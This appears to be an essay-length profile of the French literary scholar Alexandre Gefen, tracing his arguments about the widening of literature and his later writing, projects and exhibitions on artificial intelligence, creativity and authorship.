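Brisson (2021), in *De la littérature aux littératures, généalogie d'un territoire en pleine expansion*, sets out the book's six chapters, each on one way in which literature has widened: in history, geography, subject matter, genre, politics and the people who write. She believes his promise to describe and not to promote. Saussy (2021), reviewing the book for *Critical Inquiry*, finds it "not exempt from polemical verve", and this seems nearer the mark. "Short-sightedness" is not a neutral word, nor is "idolatry", which Gefen uses of the attachment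 to intransitive writing. Brisson herself quotes his last line, in which he dares to hope that the widening will continue. (Her review, like Gasnot's, appeared in Fabula's own *Acta fabula*.)

I have doubts about the parenthesis. Victor Hugo, Émile Zola and Sartre all wrote for causes during those two centuries, and Brisson reports that Gefen finds an interest in social questions even in Baudelaire, Proust and Mallarmé. Perhaps autonomy was less a period than a doctrine, one that critics and teachers held more strictly than writers did. Gefen and Perez (2019) suggest something similar in an earlier text, *Extension du domaine de la littérature*, the introduction to a set of conference papers. They say that the old regime largely persists, since we still judge books by their style, and they end by doubting that anyone ever had a stable definition of literature.

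The widening itself is easier to document. Svetlana Alexievich won the Nobel Prize in 2015 for books made of interviews. When the education ministry put Charles de Gaulle's war memoirs on the literature syllabus in 2010, teachers petitioned against the choice as a denial of their discipline. Amateurs far outnumber professionals. In a 2008 survey by the culture ministry, 8% of French people had kept a diary or personal notes in the past year and 6% had written poems, stories or novels. Another survey found that one in ten began a writing project during the lockdown of spring 2020. Gefen and Perez count 1.6 million stories in French on Wattpad.

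Gefen had argued long before, in *Ce que les réseaux font à la littérature* (2010), that Twitter and Facebook were becoming places for literature. Some of his examples treat the sites' length limits as a game. A *New York Times* journalist used Twitter, which then allowed 140 characters per post, for a thriller about a man who wakes in the desert with no memory and only a phone. Three French bloggers planned a novel in Facebook updates of 420 characters, six to eight a day for forty days.

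He is more interested in cases with no such plan. Someone posts that she is asking the rain for memories, a friend answers that the clouds will distil them drop by drop, and Gefen compares the exchange to talk in a seventeenth-century salon. Nobody has written a "work", yet the pleasure in words is much the same. He also speaks of fiction as making a "repaired reality", seven years before the book. The evidence is thin, though. He thanks several of his informants by their Twitter names, and many of his examples come from published writers, well-known bloggers and a young academic, who would have been witty anywhere.

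### From autonomy to relation

According to Rentrée littéraire, Gefen shows in *La Littérature est une affaire politique* ("Literature Is a Political Matter", 2022) that French novelists reject the old label of committed literature but still use autobiography and reportage to analyse inequality. Many also take up residencies in hospitals, retirement homes and towns, or work with migrants. The residencies matter to the argument because institutions pay writers to be useful.

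Gefen (2026) sets out his present position in *De l'autonomie à la relation*, an article first published in German in 2023 and put online by Fabula in March 2026. In it he replaces repair with "relation". He says autonomy was worth having when churches and states told people what to think, and that it gave writers a protected space under totalitarian rule. But in a secular society of competing individuals, he argues, people lack connection more than freedom. Literature can connect a reader with herself, with an author, with other readers and amateurs, or with public life. Ernaux is again his emblem, this time for her plain style, her use of sociology and her refusal to look down on the people she describes.

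"Relation" is a better word than "repair" for much of what he discusses, because it doesn't assume that everyone is wounded. But the argument about freedom is too hasty, because many governments still tell writers what to think, and a writer whose residency depends on doing good may find it hard to publish something unhelpful.

Gefen has also grown more confident that literature has effects. He now writes that it has regained power over souls and communities, and that fiction acts on social life and even on bodies. One of his examples is Alice Zeniter's novel *L'Art de perdre*, about a family of *harkis*, Algerians who served on the French side in the war of independence. Zeniter hoped to change what the word *harki* meant to her readers. A researcher could test whether she succeeded by asking people what the word means to them before and after they read the novel. In 2017 Gefen left such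 questions to psychologists and sociologists, and said their work had hardly begun.

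## How did he come to write about artificial intelligence?

Gefen first used artificial intelligence to measure texts, then made it a subject of study between 2019 and 2021. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he had held a conference on AI in fiction, written about androids in television series and won public funding for a history of AI.

### Before ChatGPT

The tool was Word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013 to compute word vectors, like those for *littérature* above, from very large collections of text. *Alexandre Gefen, Vivre avec ChatGPT. L’intelligence artificielle aura-t-elle réponse à tout ?* (Idelson, 2024) reports that Gefen discovered the power of such machines through this program. In November 2017 he gave a talk in Lausanne on the move from quantitative analysis to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which current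 AI depends. He called it the future of literary studies.

Gefen's first public role in AI was on the organising committee of the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, held in Paris from 28 to 30 October 2019. He was then one of the deputy scientific directors at the CNRS, and was responsible for a panel on the humanities and social sciences. Malik Ghallab, one of the forum's two organisers, explained in CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* that President Emmanuel Macron had announced the meeting a year earlier, and that it was meant partly to inform a future international organisation on AI.

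Gefen, Saint-Raymond and Venturini then wrote a chapter for the forum's book, *AI for Digital Humanities and Computational Social Sciences* (2021), in which they set their disciplines two tasks. The first is to think about what AI does to society, from privacy to the economy, and about what intelligence and humanity are. The second is to use machine learning in their own research. Gefen has continued to do both, and in July 2025 he and two colleagues presented a study that used AI to examine how French novels represent the sexes. But most of his writing on AI belongs to the first task.

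The conference, AI Fictions, took place online from 3 to 5 June 2021. Gefen explained where the idea came from in an interview with the journalist Estelle Spoto, *Il faut rester modestes par rapport à notre propre créativité* (Spoto, 2023). In 2018 Ross Goodwin published *1 the Road*, which Gefen says people consider the first novel by an AI, and Christie's auctioned the *Portrait d'Edmond de Belamy*. This blurred portrait was made with two neural networks trained in competition, in which one produced images and the other classified them as real or generated. Films and series were also full of AI at the time, and Gefen wanted to study the fiction that machines produce together with the fiction about them.

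The journal *Open Philosophy* accepted his article on television the day before the conference opened. In *Posthumanist Solidarity*, Gefen (2021) argues that films such as *Terminator* set people against machines, while several recent series show them living together. At first the androids in these series want freedom. In *Westworld*, visitors to a theme park rape and kill humanlike robots for amusement, until an android called Maeve gains access to her own settings and raises her intelligence. She knows that a scriptwriter put her love for her daughter into her memory, and that her wish to escape may also be programmed. She still goes back for her daughter when she could flee the park.

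In the Swedish series *Real Humans*, a group of liberated robots wonder whether a house needs a kitchen, since they don't eat, and decide that it does because they will have human friends to dinner. Gefen reads such scenes as a move from freedom to attachment, and from autonomy to interdependence. His work on literature was moving in the same direction. That April he had given a talk called "Literature and relation", and in the article he finds that androids, like Annie Ernaux's readers, need connection more than independence.

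Human actors play these androids and human writers gave them their feelings, so the series are evidence about what viewers could imagine but little evidence about machines. Gefen mostly treats them that way. He slips when he writes that in the 2010s AIs had "cheerfully passed the Turing test", in which a judge exchanging typed messages can't tell a program from a person. The best-known claim of a pass in that decade, made in 2014, was for a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old boy, which provided an excuse for its odd answers.

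### CulturIA

Gefen then ran a large project, CulturIA, until 2025. The ANR, the national research funding agency, gave it 367,360 euros for thirty-six months from December 2021. THALIM's partners on the project were the Centre Internet et Société, a CNRS unit, and the Paris centre of Inria, the national institute for computer science.

In *A Cultural History of Artificial Intelligence*, his summary for the agency, Gefen calls AI a "technoculture", meaning that to understand it one has to know its makers' stories and symbols as well as their algorithms. He planned for the team to map the field's concepts by searching the scientific literature, and to observe AI practitioners in Silicon Valley, in an Asian country keen on many uses of AI, in an authoritarian country likely to want it for social control, and in "old Europe". Historians would trace the ideas' history through archives and interviews.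 Unusually, the Inria specialists would both supply AI tools for the analysis and be among the people observed.

He defended the plan at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in February 2022. The event was already titled "Generative AI", nine months before ChatGPT's release (UC Santa Barbara, *Generative AI*, 2021). Ashley Quiroga, a student who reported on it, quotes his claim that AI belongs as much to the humanities and social sciences as to computer science. He said the best history of AI was still the opening of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, but complained that it concentrates on AI's birth within cybernetics and neglects the wider culture.

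Both respondents accepted his long view of AI's history. Fabian Offert, a scholar of the digital humanities, was tired of AI courses that go over the same few texts and questions. Rita Raley, from the English department, asked how machine learning might help uncover the history of AI, which is harder to answer. Mapping concepts by computer, as CulturIA proposed, is a start. But a program that groups articles by their vocabulary will miss precursors of AI who used none of the modern words, and a long history has to include them.

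CulturIA held many events. In 2023, Gefen and the composer Karol Beffa coordinated *IA, imaginaires et arts contemporains*, which combined a day of lectures with a film accompanied by live music. The next month, CulturIA held a two-day conference, *Penser et créer avec les IA génératives*, whose partners included philosophers of science and the médialab of Sciences Po. It also held a film festival and ran an online seminar on the history of AI for several years. Gefen's publications from the period are mostly about art, fiction and philosophy. Judging by their titles, none reports on fieldwork among engineers, the most original part of the plan, though other members of the team may have published it.

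### What a machine can invent

*Créativités artificielles* ("Artificial Creativities"), the volume that came out of AI Fictions, appeared in March 2023, when millions of people had just tried ChatGPT. Gefen told Spoto that the title doesn't contradict itself, because a machine can now endlessly produce things that nobody has seen before.

He contrasts this with Raymond Queneau's *Cent mille milliards de poèmes* (1961). Queneau wrote ten sonnets with the same rhymes and cut the pages into strips, one for each line. A reader can combine any of the ten first lines with any of the ten second lines and so on, which gives 10¹⁴ possible poems, the hundred thousand billion of the title. Gefen calls the results predictable. An AI also combines elements from the past, he says, but in ways far too complex to resemble building with Lego bricks.

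Queneau's method differs from a language model's in how the combinations are checked, not in how many there are. Queneau wrote every line himself and made sure that each would fit with the others. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces could in principle arrange fourteen of them in about 6 × 10⁶⁵ ways, nearly all rubbish. It has to infer from its training texts which combinations are worth producing, and nobody has checked them beforehand.

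Gefen said in 2023 that an image generator such as DALL-E does not reproduce the creative process. It abstracts from existing images how images are put together, then makes a new one. In his view, the result is original but close to what we expected of the machine, and it doesn't surprise us as a human artist can. He added that people should be modest about their own creativity, since so many artists draw on what already exists.

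That last argument is weaker than it looks. Queneau's use of the sonnet shows that artists can borrow and still invent, but a program could borrow just as much and invent less. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) is much gloomier about automated expression. It lists "cultural sterilisation" among the dangers and discusses them in light of Plato's reflections on alphabetic writing. Gefen set out a related fear of his own in his next book.

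### Living with ChatGPT

*Vivre avec ChatGPT* ("Living with ChatGPT"; Gefen, 2023) is a short popular essay. In the subtitle, Gefen promises to cover seducing, thinking, creating, learning and getting rich. Eight chapters explain the program and eight show how to use it, and in each he questions ChatGPT and comments on its answers. He says he is neither for nor against technology. According to Idelson, he argues that people should use the tool but learn how it works, and weigh its benefits against its risks as a doctor does with a treatment.

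Gefen starts from the autocomplete on a phone. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. If the text is the start of Proust's novel, "Longtemps, je me suis couché de bonne", almost all the probability goes to "heure", because the sentence is so common in the training texts. After "That evening he", hundreds of verbs are plausible. The program picks one partly at random, usually from the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The results are endlessly varied but tend towards the usual. OpenAI also paid people to write and rate answers, and Gefen stresses how much human labour this took.

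Gefen argues that ChatGPT's apparent common sense depends on the values in its training texts, about 90% of them in English, and on the opinions of the workers who instructed it. Such systems can be "intrinsically conservative", repeating the prejudices and conspiracy theories of the web. He worries about their use in recruitment, a "robotisation of morality" and an "algorithmic state". He also thinks lawyers, journalists and teachers are under threat.

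Gefen's most interesting worry is about how AI affects language. Frédéric Kaplan, a specialist in robots, had described Google's auctions of search words to advertisers as "linguistic capitalism", which encourages people to write in regular ways. Gefen suggests that chatbots may lead to a "gentle regularisation of thought". If everyone gets used to starting from the likeliest phrase, unusual ideas could become rarer without anyone forbidding them. In January 2025 he gave a talk at a conference in New Orleans on how editorial assistance standardizes stories. He shares part of the fear of sterilisation, but he hasn't concluded that writers should avoid AI.

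The book is more cheerful than this list suggests. In one exchange Gefen greets the program as "mon chat", a French endearment meaning "my cat", and it calls him its dear human. He confesses to an "intimate fascination", and says that knowing how to get what he wants from the chatbot is like being in an old couple. Idelson finds him very lucid, but thinks he sometimes leans towards the fascination. He also regrets that Gefen makes little use of communication studies, where scholars have argued since the 1990s over whether people and digital devices can really interact. This is a fair complaint about a book made of conversations with a machine, because the machine's friendliness is a product feature and a reader charmed by it may forget the chapter on who trained it.

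The book ends with twenty tips, and Gefen urges readers to check every answer carefully. In tip 17, he recommends ChatGPT as a "formidable" translator of all the world's languages. Idelson, who works on Réunion, tried it on creoles and found that even the GPT-4 version confused Caribbean creoles with those of the Indian Ocean and elsewhere. Gefen was probably thinking of languages with many speakers and a lot of text online. By October 2026 he was treating the matter as a question, in a lecture called "Can AIs translate literary texts?"

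Several of his statements about the limits of AI are now out of date. In 2023 he wrote that language models could not yet keep learning from the news, and told readers not to expect investigative journalism or an original critical view from them. Chatbots now search the web as they answer, although the underlying models still don't learn continuously. He thought AIs could solve mathematical problems but not produce a scientific demonstration. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. He also thought the old myth of machines overpowering people was far from coming true. He was judging a program that answered questions one at a time, whereas companies now let AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision.

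That November, he advised novelists to learn to use ChatGPT, which might draft a description or an opening, but not to expect it to write a best-seller. He said it couldn't write a whole book because it couldn't produce a long enough text and because its makers had trained it to avoid hatred, violence and sex, without which a novel would be "a little bland". Length is no longer an obstacle. The second reason has held up better because a company that sells one assistant to schools, offices and novelists still has to restrain it, although writers can also choose models with fewer rules.

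### Who is the author?

Roland Barthes declared the author dead in a 1967 essay. Critics at the time often explained a book by its writer's life and intentions. Barthes answered that a text is made of other texts, which the reader brings together. The writer, whom he renamed the "scriptor", has no passions to express, only an immense dictionary to draw on. An essay in the Australian magazine Overland points out that this fits a language model well, which could be described as the automation of all that earlier reading.

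The title of Gefen's essay "The Author's Second Death", published in *Poetics Today* in 2024, adapts Barthes's phrase "the death of the author". Barthes denied the author authority over a text's meaning, but a person still chose the words. A language model can produce a page whose words no person chose, so a second death would be more literal. Gefen had already addressed the problem in three lectures in 2023 on whose "voice" one hears in ChatGPT.

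The year before the essay, he had offered Spoto a more tentative view: perhaps the creativity now belongs to the person who writes the prompt, the instruction to the machine. He called this "delegated creativity" and compared it to conducting an orchestra. A conductor has studied the score and can hear a wrong note, so the comparison suits a writer who rejects forty versions and knows why, but it overstates the contribution of someone who types one line and keeps the first result.

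Gefen also uses the word "augmented" for this. In "Augmented creativity", a chapter of *Vivre avec ChatGPT*, he predicts that generative AI will become an ordinary assistant in much creative work. In April 2025 he wrote in *Esprit* about what is at stake in "augmented art". The word implies that a human being stays in charge and the machine adds to what she can do. It leaves out the cases in which the machine takes something away, such as the hours of bad drafts in which a young writer finds out what she wants to say. His lecture to a conference in Abu Dhabi in October 2026 was titled "Augmented creativity in question".

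He could test these ideas on actual works by curating exhibitions, first at Enghien-les-Bains in 2024 and then at the Jeu de Paume in Paris. The Paris exhibition, *Le monde selon l'IA* ("The World Through AI"), which he curated with Antonio Somaini, Ada Ackerman and Pia Viewing, ran from April to September 2025. Its subtitle, "Exploring latent spaces", refers to the way a model stores what it has learned. Each image corresponds to a point, given by a list of numbers, and similar images lie close together. An artist can choose a point between two known images and have the model generate the image at that point.

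For *Hyperphantasia* (2022), Justine Emard used competing networks, like those behind the Belamy portrait, to produce endless variations on the drawings in the Chauvet cave. The variations resemble drawings made more than 30,000 years ago, but nobody ever drew them on rock. In *La Quatrième Mémoire* (2025), Grégory Chatonsky filled a generated film with alternative versions of himself. Both artists plainly made important decisions about which drawings or whose life to start from and what to do with the results. It is still hard to name a single author for Emard's piece, because the prehistoric artists supplied everything that makes the lines recognizable.

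### The work of 2026

Gefen has responded by looking for authors before the modern author. On 24 September 2026 he opened a seminar at the Sorbonne called "With the Muses: a counter-history of the author, from Calliope to AI". In his introduction, he treated the individual author as a myth whose origins can be traced. He lists sessions through to 2027 on writing with the Muses, from oral tradition, anonymously, with a copyist, as a ghostwriter, in pairs and on a production line. He had taken the same approach in *L'Idée de littérature*, where he dated the idea of literature, which seems permanent.

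This history should make shared or uncertain authorship less shocking, but it is less helpful for understanding AI. Copyists and ghostwriters are people with their own reasons, so one could ask a copyist why he changed a line, and a ghostwriter can argue with her employer about a change. Gefen wrote in 2023 that an AI has no body, history or feelings, though he didn't rule out that it might one day acquire emotions by imitating them. If he was right that it lacks all three, it doesn't fit easily alongside copyists and ghostwriters.

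He also edited *Histoire culturelle de l'IA* ("A Cultural History of AI"), the collective volume of CulturIA's results, for CNRS Éditions in 2026. (His CV lists it under an earlier title, *L'Intelligence artificielle : une histoire*.) That October he discussed it with the philosopher Pierre Cassou-Noguès and Carla Marand at the history festival in Blois. The same month he spoke on AI and literature to people who train French teachers around Versailles, and in November he lectured in Rouen on "the Flaubert chatbot", before a conversation with the novelist Hervé Le Tellier. The study day there was about whether a machine could have style.

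Since September 2026 Gefen has led the "Art and Creation" strand of H-AI TEAM, a four-year programme on collaboration between people and machines. The state investment plan France 2030 funds the programme. Its coordinator is Philippe Huneman, a philosopher of science who edited a journal issue with Gefen on writing and thinking with language models. The programme's full name is "Human–AI Teams, Integrated Agency and Morality", so its members will have to consider who is responsible for a joint work as well as who made it.
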